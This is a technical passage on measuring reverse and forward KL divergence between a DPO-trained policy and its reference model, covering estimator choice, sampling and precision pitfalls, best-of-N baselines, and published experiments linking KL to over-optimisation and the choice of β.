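In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusal rates, although filtering the data raised them more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall in chosen likelihood was largely suppressed in runs with such a term, but it didn't test whether the fall would have appeared without the term.

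If the chosen responses are distributed like the reference model's, the added term equals α times the forward KL plus a constant. It then penalises drift, but only weakly when the policy moves probability to responses the reference model rarely produces. In the example where 10% of the probability went to a new response, the term would rise by only 0.105α, while the reverse KL would be 9.7 nats. The term also makes the logs harder to interpret, because it keeps the chosen reward from falling even when the policy has drifted on other responses.

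## Measuring KL after training

To measure reverse KL after a DPO run, a developer needs both models, a few hundred prompts and new responses from the trained policy.

### The procedure

1. Choose held-out prompts that resemble what users will ask.
2. Sample a response to each prompt from the trained policy, at temperature 1 and without truncation.
3. Run both models over each prompt and response, and record the log-probability that each model gives to every response token.
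4. Subtract the reference model's log-probabilities from the policy's and add up the differences within each response. The sum is the response's log-ratio, ℓ.
5. Average the log-ratios over all responses.

In pseudocode:

```
for prompt in held_out_prompts:
    y  = policy.sample(prompt, temperature=1, top_p=1, top_k=off)
    lp = policy.token_logprobs(prompt, y)      # response tokens only
    lr = reference.token_logprobs(prompt, y)   # the same token IDs
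    ratios.append(sum(lp - lr))
    lengths.append(len(y))

kl           = mean(ratios)
std_error    = std(ratios) / sqrt(len(ratios))
kl_per_token = sum(ratios) / sum(lengths)
```

Lambert gives a shorter version of this code in his lecture on regularisation. A working script also has to leave out the prompt tokens and any padding. It should include the token that ends the response, because the policy has also learned when to stop. It should pass the sampled token IDs directly to the reference model, because decoding them to text and encoding it again can split the same words into different tokens.

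Generation takes most of the time. The two models don't have to be in memory together, since the script can generate and score with the policy before loading the reference.

Sampling one response to each of 1,000 prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average KL than sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts, because extra responses to the same prompt average out the randomness of sampling but not the differences between prompts.

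### Schulman's three estimators

Averaging ℓ gives the right answer in the long run, but single values are noisy and many are negative, although KL itself can't be. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this estimator with two alternatives that are never negative. In the notation used here:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

k2 is biased, but for small drift it agrees with KL to second order. k3 is k1 plus a term, exp(−ℓ) − 1, whose average over the policy's own responses is exactly zero. It therefore leaves the average unchanged, and it tends to be high when ℓ is low, which cancels some of the noise.

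The table applies all three to the earlier three-response example, with the policy's probabilities rounded to two decimals.

| | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | |
| k1 | −1.02 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| k2 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| k3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

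k1 and k3 both average to the true KL, but k3 has a third of the spread, so it needs about a ninth as many samples for the same precision. k2 is about 7% too high.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of Gaussian distributions with the same width and slightly different means. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, while those of k2 and k3 were 1.42 times the KL. The bias of k2 was 0.2% of the KL. At 0.5 nats, k2's bias had grown to 25%, and k3's standard deviation was 1.7 times the KL, compared with 2 times for k1. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2, which is fair for the distances he tried, but DPO policies can be much further from the reference, at tens of nats over a whole response.

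### Why k3 fails on whole responses

The variance of k3 is

Var(k3) = Var(ℓ) + Var(exp(−ℓ)) − 2 × (reverse KL + forward KL)

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the covariance of ℓ and exp(−ℓ) is minus the sum of the two KL divergences, which gives the last term. k3 has lower variance than k1 only when the variance of exp(−ℓ) is less than twice that sum. For a response with ℓ = −20, exp(−ℓ) is about 500 million.

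In Schulman's Gaussian setting, where the variances can be worked out exactly, k3 has lower variance than k1 up to a KL of about 0.63 nats. At 10 nats, the standard deviation is 4.5 for k1 and about 22,000 for k3.

A typical measurement won't show this enormous spread, because the responses that cause it are rare. If nearly every sampled response has a large positive ℓ, then exp(−ℓ) is close to zero and k3 is close to ℓ − 1. The average is then up to 1 nat too low, unless the sample includes one of the rare responses, which makes it far too high.

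Amini and colleagues saw a similar result with a real DPO policy. They started from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, trained it with DPO to write positive reviews, and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 short prompts. The table gives the estimated KL in nats, with its standard deviation, for different numbers of responses per prompt.

| | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
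| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact sum at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

k3 was 16 times as noisy as k1 and about half a nat too low. They put the bias down to numerical instability, though too few rare responses would have the same effect. The responses that caused the trouble were often negative reviews, which the reference model wrote readily and the trained policy almost never did.

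The usual solution is to apply k3 to each token's log-ratio and add up the results. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) writes k1 and k3 this way, and both remain unbiased for the KL of the whole response. Log-ratios of single tokens are mostly small, so the exponential rarely gets out of hand. It still can. If the policy happens to pick a token to which it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference 0.9, k1 for that token is −6.8 and k3 is 892. (The same paper warns that some uses of these estimators in training give biased gradients, but a measurement after training needs no gradient.)

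k3 also has the drawback that it can hide a mistake. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation of one implementation, it is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy being scored. On other tokens, such as a preference dataset, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither KL divergence. If the responses in the three-response example came from the reference model, k3 would average 0.45, while the reverse KL is 0.32 and the forward KL 0.33. k1 would at least warn the developer of the mistake, because its average would be negative.

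### Summing over the vocabulary

Amini and colleagues recommend a different way to reduce the noise. At each position in a sampled response, both models have already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary, not just for the one that the policy picked. So the code can calculate the KL divergence of the next-token distributions exactly:

Σ_v π_θ(v|s_t) × [log π_θ(v|s_t) − log π_ref(v|s_t)]

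where v runs over the vocabulary. Adding this up over the positions in a response and averaging over responses gives the reverse KL, by the identity in the first section.

Suppose the policy gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. k1 is 0.59 nats if the policy samples the more likely token and −1.61 if it samples the other. Summing over both tokens gives the exact KL at this step, 0.37 nats, whichever token is sampled. Some noise remains because the preceding text is still randomly sampled.

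This estimator is provably unbiased, never negative, and never higher in variance than k1. In the paper's experiment, it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, which about halves the number of responses needed. The saving is useful but modest, and k1 was already accurate to within a few per cent on a few hundred prompts.

The additional computation is small compared with running the models, but memory can be more of a problem. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the log-probabilities for one 500-token response take about 256 MB per model at 32-bit precision, so the code should process responses in small batches and keep only the sums.

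### Temperature and truncation

All of these estimators assume that the responses are ordinary samples from the policy, but chat software often changes the sampling. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the code samples this way but scores with the unmodified probabilities, the average no longer estimates a KL divergence. The table shows the effect in the three-response example.

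| How the responses were sampled | Average of k1 | Average of k3 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Always the likeliest response | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Truncation that removes A | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Here k1 is too high, but it can also be negative. If the policy gives its most likely token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives the same token 0.9, always picking that token makes k1 −0.59 nats. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* lists top-k sampling as one cause of negative KL estimates. Another is a minimum response length, which stops the policy from ending a response even when it gives the end token a high probability. The FAQ recommends switching off these settings.

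The k1 and per-token k3 estimators in the table have the same average if the samples come from the policy, so a clear gap between them points to a sampling error. They can agree by accident, and k3 may be noisy, but comparing them takes no extra model runs.

To measure how far the policy has moved at the temperature users get, developers can divide both models' logits by that temperature before computing the log-probabilities. In the example, treating each response as a single token, this gives 1.15 nats at temperature 0.5. This is a true KL divergence, but it is between two sharper distributions, so it isn't comparable with figures measured at temperature 1.

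### Length, chat templates and precision

Longer responses usually have a higher KL, and training can change both response length and drift per token, so the average length is worth reporting along with the KL.

Per-token figures can also mislead, because they depend on how they are averaged. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and another has 490, and each has a log-ratio of 5 nats. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.02 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token figures gives 0.26. The pseudocode uses the first method, which prevents a few very short responses from dominating the result.

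Limiting the number of new tokens also lowers the measured KL. If generation stops at 512 tokens, the average is a correct KL for the first 512 tokens but a lower bound for complete responses.

Chat templates can add drift that has little to do with content. A template is the set of markers that software places around the user's message and the model's reply. A reference model that never learned the marker that ends a reply might give it a probability of one in a million, while the policy gives it 99%. That marker alone then adds 13.8 nats to each response. This is a real difference between the two distributions, but a developer interested in the wording of answers should report it separately. Formatting the prompt differently for the two models is an error, because they then receive different prompts.

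Numerical precision matters less but limits how small a drift one can detect. Most large models run in 16-bit formats, and generation and training software round differently. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning system, compared the log-probabilities from two such programs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The absolute difference was 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, which stores more digits of each number. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) also found a closer match in FP16 when it sampled responses in one program and scored them with the same weights in another. If 0.0122 is a typical error per token and the errors are independent, they add up to roughly 0.3 nats over 500 tokens, and averaging over many responses removes most of that.

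Errors in log-probabilities that all point in the same direction add up over a response. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a KL divergence of about 0.001 between the generation and training software in a reinforcement learning run where both used the same model. If that figure is per token, it comes to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens. A developer who takes the policy's log-probabilities from the generation software and the reference's from the training software would measure this much drift even for an untrained policy. Scoring both models with the same program and precision avoids most of this error.

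Even a single program can give different results for the same input, because the order in which it adds numbers depends on how many requests it processes at once. Thinking Machines ran the same prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the relevant operations to be independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed a test on a smaller model from 26 to 42 seconds. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source set-up in which generation and training give bit-for-bit identical results. These numerical differences matter little for a policy that is 10 nats from the reference model, but anyone reporting a drift of only 0.2 nats needs to account for them.

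### Which prompts to use

KL varies from prompt to prompt, so the reported average depends on which prompts are used. Training prompts are a poor choice because the policy has been fitted to them. KL on held-out prompts from the same source measures how far the policy moved on the task it was trained for, but not on other tasks. DPO changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so training on summaries could also change how it answers medical questions or refuses dangerous requests. The drift on those prompts may be larger or smaller and has to be measured separately.

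An average KL over mixed prompts can hide large drift on a small share of them. If the policy is 2 nats from the reference on 98% of prompts and 50 nats away on the other 2%, the average is just under 3 nats. It is better to report KL separately for different kinds of prompts, including some unrelated to the preference data. If the model is meant to refuse unsafe requests, the prompts should include such requests, since Razin and colleagues found that DPO could undo refusals within one epoch.

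Reading the responses with the highest log-ratios is also useful. The reference model was least likely to write these responses, relative to the policy, and they often show what contributes to the KL estimate.

A KL estimate based on sampled responses can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 0.1% to a response that the reference produces with probability e^(−100). This response contributes 0.09 nats to the true KL. A sample of 500 responses from the policy has a 61% chance of not including it, in which case the estimated KL omits its contribution. The omission doesn't show up in the standard error either, which is calculated from the same 500 responses.

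### Forward KL

To measure forward KL, a developer samples responses from the reference model, scores them under both models as before, and averages −ℓ. The per-token version of k3 becomes exp(ℓ) − 1 − ℓ. The developer can store these responses and reuse them for every checkpoint, so each new measurement only requires scoring them under the policy.

Schulman also gives an estimator of forward KL that uses the policy's samples, weighting each response by exp(−ℓ). It is of little use when the policy has drifted far, because the responses that contribute most to forward KL are ones the policy no longer generates, so they won't be in the sample.

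The narrowed and shifted policies in the first section showed that reverse KL rises only slightly when the policy stops producing some of the reference model's text, and forward KL rises only slightly when the policy starts producing text that the reference model rarely would. Over-optimisation tends to produce such new text, so reverse KL is more useful for detecting it.

Forward KL may be the better guide to forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before training. Lambert cites *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), in which forward KL on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. That result comes from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so it may not carry over to DPO. But measuring both forward and reverse KL on the same prompts takes little more work than measuring one.

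### The reference model against itself

A KL estimate of 12 nats means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline comes from running the whole procedure with the reference model in place of the policy. The result should be zero, and any difference from zero is the noise floor of the measurement. This test exposes mismatched templates, wrong token IDs and differences in precision. The two copies have to go through the same separate steps as the real models would, with the same programs and batch sizes, because comparing a set of log-probabilities with itself would always give zero.

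This test can't detect a wrong sampling temperature. Each response has the same probability under both copies, so every log-ratio is zero wherever the text came from. Comparing k1 with k3 on the real policy is meant to catch that mistake.

A developer can also measure KL at every saved checkpoint, using the same prompts and settings, and plot it against training steps, much as a PPO user would. A sudden rise indicates when the policy changed. Another useful comparison is how far supervised fine-tuning moved the reference model from its own starting point. If DPO has moved the policy five times as far as that fine-tuning did, the change deserves a closer look, though this isn't proof of a problem.

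### The best-of-N yardstick

A comparison that needs no other training run is best-of-N sampling. It draws N responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the best one. Its KL from the reference model is approximately

log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived by giving each response a rank u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The rank of the best of N draws has density N × u^(N−1), so its log-ratio to the single-draw density is log N + (N − 1) × log u. The average of log u under the best-of-N density is −1/N, which gives the formula.

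| N | Formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rates are against a single response from the reference model, scored with the same reward model. They follow from a limit of N/(N+1), which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. A policy can evidently improve much by one measure of reward while moving only 2 or 3 nats from the reference model. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-N would take about 60,000 draws per prompt, so a DPO policy at that distance has moved further than anyone would go with that method.

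Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same. If a model has only two possible responses, both equally likely, best-of-N can do no more than always return the better one, which gives a KL divergence from the reference of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and rises without limit as N grows.

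They show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ if the model gives no response a probability above δ. With N = 16 and δ = 10^(−6), this is 0.0005 nats, so the formula is accurate for long, open-ended answers. It is inaccurate for questions with one obvious answer. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was already well above the true KL at N of about 20 for prompts such as a request for the capital of France.

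In such cases, Beirami and colleagues offer a bound that uses the probability ε that the reference model gives to the returned response:

KL ≤ average of log[(1 − (1 − ε)^N) / ε]

In the two-response case, this estimator gives the correct value of 0.69 nats at N = 16. For very rare responses it approaches log N, which is nearly 1 nat too high. The paper also proposes a more accurate estimator, but it is only conjectured that its average never falls below the true KL.

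A variant of this procedure, which samples from the reference model until a response reaches a set score, has an exact KL. If a fraction w of the reference model's responses reach that score, the KL is log(1/w). Accepting one response in 16 gives a KL of 2.77 nats, and accepting one in 22,000 gives 10 nats. These examples show how large a given KL is, but a DPO policy at 10 nats need not resemble the best 1 in 22,000 of the reference model's responses, because KL measures only how far the policy moved, and its responses may have become worse.

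### Why there is no universal threshold

Hugging Face's FAQ advises keeping KL between 0 and 10 in reinforcement learning, "to ensure the model's generated text remains close to what the reference model produces". Its sample code generates at most 32 tokens. Ten nats over 32 tokens is 0.31 nats per token, and at that rate a 500-token answer would reach 156 nats. A fixed limit of 10 nats therefore allows less drift per token as replies get longer.

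A per-token limit would not solve the problem, because KL doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose a policy starts every answer with a polite phrase that the reference uses once in a million responses, and is otherwise unchanged. Its reverse KL is 13.8 nats. Suppose another policy complies with dangerous requests 10% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference, and is otherwise unchanged. Its reverse KL on those requests is only 0.14 nats, and the average over ordinary traffic would be far smaller.

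A KL threshold can still work within one project, where the prompts, response lengths, sampling settings and reference model stay the same. To set it, the developer has to measure KL and quality on the same checkpoints and find the KL at which quality begins to fall.

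## Experiments that measured KL and quality together

Several groups have measured KL and quality on the same DPO checkpoints, and others have measured quality across a range of β. In most of these experiments, the policy improves at first as it drifts from the reference model, then gets worse. However, the best β varies between experiments, from 0.01 to about 10.

### Reward at each KL in the DPO paper

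The earliest comparison is in the 2023 DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, then trained it to continue the opening of a review with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and scored the trained policies, so they knew the true reward.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports 22 training runs, including DPO at four values of β, PPO at four target KLs, and some simpler methods such as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Every 100 steps, the policy was sampled on test prompts to measure its average reward, scored by a sentiment classifier, and its reverse KL from the reference model over whole responses. DPO had the highest reward at every KL. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

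This last result is better evidence about PPO's optimisation than about reward models. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective has the highest reward that any policy can have at its KL. PPO was trained on that objective with the true reward, so it must have stopped short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues had already tuned one of their two versions of true-reward PPO, but better tuning might still have narrowed the gap.

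The experiment wasn't a good test for over-optimisation, because the task was simple and every label agreed with the judge. In their discussion, the researchers wondered whether a slight fall in win rate late in a separate dialogue run was over-optimisation, but they reported no KL for that run.

### An 11-billion-parameter preference model as judge

Tang and colleagues looked for the decline directly. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons and used it to relabel the whole dataset. They then trained much smaller policies on the new labels. The paper gives their size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. The same preference model judged each policy's summaries against those of a strong policy that had trained online with it.

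Models were trained for 20,000 steps at two learning rates for each loss function and value of β. Every 2,000 steps, the KL was estimated from samples and the win rate was estimated on 256 prompts from the training set. As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell. All the loss functions, including those of DPO and IPO, reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL.

The judge that scored the policies had also labelled their training data, so disagreement between labellers and judge can't explain the fall in quality.

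With DPO, β of about 1 gave the best performance over the course of training. At β = 0.01, policies easily reached a large KL and lost quality, while at β = 100 they stayed too close to the reference to improve much. Points from runs with different β formed one curve, so a developer could probably reach a given KL and win rate by changing either β or the number of training steps. This resembles the RLHF result in the 2022 paper on reward models, where quality depended on the policy's accumulated KL and not on β.

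The figure of 1 is approximate. When Tang and colleagues summarised each β by the 90th percentile of its win rates, DPO did best at about 10. In another experiment on the same collection of summaries, they used the original human labels and had Google's PaLM 2 compare the policies with the reference model on 2,000 examples. The best β was then between 0.1 and 1. The ideal margin is inversely proportional to β, so it is 100 times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 10.

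### Pythia models at three sizes

In the most detailed study, published in 2024, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and SLiC. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then trained each model with each loss at seven values of β. They trained each of these 63 combinations for one epoch on about 92,000 human-labelled pairs.

The experiments evaluated the final policy and four intermediate checkpoints from each run. Each one generated summaries for 256 held-out prompts, sampled at temperature 1 with a limit of 512 tokens, and its KL from the reference model was measured. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each summary with the one in the dataset, with the two shown in random order to reduce position bias.

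With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. This pattern held even among just the final policies, which had all trained for the same number of steps, so longer training can't be the only cause.

Runs with a loose constraint (a small β) did best after about a quarter of the epoch, and then their win rates fell while KL kept rising. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The decline began before DPO had used any pair twice, so it doesn't depend on repeated training on the same pairs. Training for the full epoch and keeping the last checkpoint would have produced a worse model than stopping early, and the loss would not have clearly shown the decline.

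With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 3 percentage points, so the position of the peak in any single run is uncertain. The pattern across so many runs is more reliable. Rafailov and colleagues also found the same pattern when they trained Gemma 2 2B, a newer Google model, with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues.

### The over-optimisation curve

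To describe the rise and fall, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from the 2022 paper on reward models:

R(d) = d × (α − b × log d), with d = √KL(π_θ || π_ref)

The constants α and b come from fitting the curve to the data, and b is unrelated to DPO's β. R came from the gold reward model in the earlier paper, but Rafailov and colleagues used the GPT-4 win rate instead for DPO. R is best read as the gain over the reference model, because the formula gives zero at d = 0, where the policy is still the reference model.

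The first term, α × d, makes quality rise with distance, and the second pulls it down again. The slope of the curve is α − b × log d − b. Setting this to zero puts the peak at

d* = e^(α/b − 1)

where the gain is b × d*. If u is the distance relative to the peak, d/d*, the gain as a share of the peak gain is u × (1 − log u). The constants therefore set the position and height of the peak, but the curve always has the same shape.

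Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula had about half the error of a quadratic in KL itself. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The table compares the formula with the quadratic in d, assuming that the quadratic also starts from zero.

| KL relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, fitted formula | Share of peak gain, quadratic in d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 68% | 53% |
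| 0.25 times | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 times | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 92% | 83% |
| 4 times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | −195% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the peak, so a developer doesn't need to find the best KL exactly. Missing it by a factor of two would reduce the gain by less than a fifth. But at four times the best KL, the policy keeps most of its improvement under one curve and loses all of it under the other. The experiments support √KL as the measure of distance, but they don't show which curve to use for extrapolation.

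### Model size and the choice of loss

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and had lower win rates. The smaller model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

IPO seemed less prone to over-optimisation in general, but this doesn't show that it produces better policies at a given KL. At the same β, its policies usually ended closer to the reference, partly because its loss scales β differently. A policy that never moves past the distance at which quality peaks can't show a decline. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, where each loss covered a wide range of distances, IPO and DPO reached about the same peak quality. IPO's advantage may therefore be that it makes overshooting the peak less likely.

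Rafailov and colleagues also tried penalising long responses, since DPO tends to make responses longer. This changed the relation between KL and win rate but didn't remove the decline.

### Lower β on chat models

Chat models can need a much lower β than the summarisation models did. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one based on Mistral and one, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. They trained on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had scored, for three epochs at each β and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2, and a correction removed the effect of answer length.

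The table gives these win rates. The last column is the share of validation pairs in which the Mistral policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| β | Mistral win rate | Tulu 2 win rate | Mistral ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% | 54.4% |
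| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | Degenerate | 70.4% |

The best β values were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, well below the 0.1 that the developers of Tulu 2 and of Zephyr, an earlier DPO model based on Mistral, had used. With about 800 test prompts, differences of a point or less mean little, so 0.01 and 0.02 are effectively tied for Mistral. The failures at low β are much clearer. For Tulu 2, training with a quarter of the best β produced a degenerate policy.

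The ranking accuracies help explain why some drift is useful. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the rejected response the higher probability in more than half of the pairs. DPO reverses such a ranking only if the margin exceeds the reference model's preference for the rejected response, which happened more often at a smaller β. But accuracy kept improving at β = 0.005, where the win rate had already fallen, so ranking more of the stored pairs correctly evidently didn't guarantee better answers.

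Liu and colleagues measured changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens on the validation set instead of KL on new samples. At a smaller β, more tokens had very large changes. The researchers suggest that these extreme changes make the model unstable. This is plausible, but without the KL of each policy we can't tell whether the two models began to fail at the same distance from their references.

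They also tried a reference model other than the policy's starting point. With the stronger Mistral Instruct v0.2 as the reference, the Mistral policy scored 20.25% at β = 1. This beat its best result with the usual reference, which used a β one-hundredth as large. But the stronger reference model scores 20.55% by itself, so the policy may simply have learned to imitate a better model.

Tulu 2 didn't benefit from the same reference. Its best score was 7.85%, lower than before DPO, and it degenerated at β = 0.1 and below. With Llama 3 70B Instruct as the reference, it reached 11.17%, again at β = 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained. When the policy doesn't start at the reference, KL from the reference doesn't show how far training has moved the policy, so a developer would also need to measure KL from the starting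 model.

### ε-DPO and TR-DPO

Standard DPO uses one β and one reference model throughout. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, propose ε-DPO, which can use a different β for each pair. At each step, the code considers a slightly lower and a slightly higher value:

β_low = β / (1 + ε) and β_high = β / (1 − ε)

It then estimates how strongly the policy would favour the chosen response over the rejected one at each value. Training extra models to find out would be far too slow, so the code combines the token scores, or logits, of the two models it already has:

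- For β_low, it uses (1 + ε) × policy logits − ε × reference logits, which exaggerates the difference between the models.
- For β_high, it uses (1 − ε) × policy logits + ε × reference logits, which reduces the difference.

Training uses β_low for a pair if the preference for the chosen response grows steadily as β falls, and β_high if it grows steadily as β rises. Otherwise β stays the same for that pair. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

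The estimate comes from the closed-form optimum in the DPO derivation. If π*_β is the optimal policy at β, the optimal policy at β/λ is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) × π*_β(y|x)^λ

For whole responses, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is then the reference model's difference plus λ times the margin. A lower β means a larger λ, so the rule would lower β when the margin is positive and raise it when the margin is negative. Combining logits token by token only approximates this, so the margin's sign doesn't strictly determine how the actual rule changes β. But Lee and colleagues found smaller average margins on the pairs for which the rule raises β.

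Since DPO makes most margins positive, one would expect ε-DPO to lower β on balance during training. If ε were 0.01 and the method chose the lower value for every pair, β would halve in about 70 steps. In experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a larger ε made both forward KL and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rise faster.

TR-DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps β fixed and updates the reference model during training. One version replaces the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals. The other merges the weights of the two models, much as TRL's `sync_ref_model` does. Updating the reference shrinks the margins, which strengthens the DPO gradient again. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 30 nats has a weight of about 0.05 in the gradient, and replacing the reference with the policy returns the weight to 0.5. But the new reference no longer keeps the policy near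 the original reference, so repeated updates can move the policy far from where it started.

Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues with DPO, ε-DPO and two versions of TR-DPO, setting β to 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They used PairRM, a model that ranks responses, to compare each policy's responses with the chosen ones in the test set, and plotted win rate against KL. The main text doesn't specify the direction of the KL for this plot. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the reference than DPO and ε-DPO did, and at the same KL they performed worse than ε-DPO.

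TR-DPO looks better on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Lee and colleagues took the TR-DPO figures from a report by TR-DPO's own developers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| TR-DPO, replacing the reference | 42.8% | 47.2% |
| TR-DPO, merging weights | 43.5% | 46.8% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% |

TR-DPO beat DPO on both measures even though it tends to drift further from the reference model, so a higher KL doesn't always mean a worse model. The Gemma comparison is limited evidence against TR-DPO, because it covers one small model and Lee and colleagues may have tuned TR-DPO less carefully than their own method.

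It is less clear that ε-DPO works because it picks the right β for each pair. β-DPO, an earlier method, raises β when margins are large, which is roughly the opposite rule. Yet it also beat DPO, with a reported length-controlled win rate of 43.4%. Both methods may benefit from changing the average β during training, but these results don't isolate that effect.

### How the KL budget should grow with the data

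If over-optimisation comes from learning too much from too little data, a larger dataset should allow a larger KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how much larger. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that after M comparisons, a policy with a KL of at most K can gain no more than

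σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K reflects how much reward a given amount of drift can add. It grows with the square root of KL, so quadrupling the KL at most doubles the gain. The limit from M depends on how many responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is typically about σ × √(2 × log n) above the mean.

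Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), extra drift can't raise the limit. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by only about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. For a dataset of 92,000 pairs, the useful budget would be about 12 nats if every response were relevant to every prompt, and about 5 nats if one in a thousand were. Song and colleagues' DPO policies, trained on summaries from the same source, drifted several times further than that.

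These budgets are too strict to apply literally because they assume independent rewards, under which a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data. Real networks generalise from one response to another, so a policy can learn to write good responses that aren't in any pair. The square-root law also doesn't describe how efficiently a training method uses its KL.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, they ran best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts with values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward.

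For the smallest reward model, a fit based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. These two fits are hard to tell apart, although √(log M) fitted the larger models better when labels were noiseless. A fit based on √M explained only 80.3%. The gains from more data slow down, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

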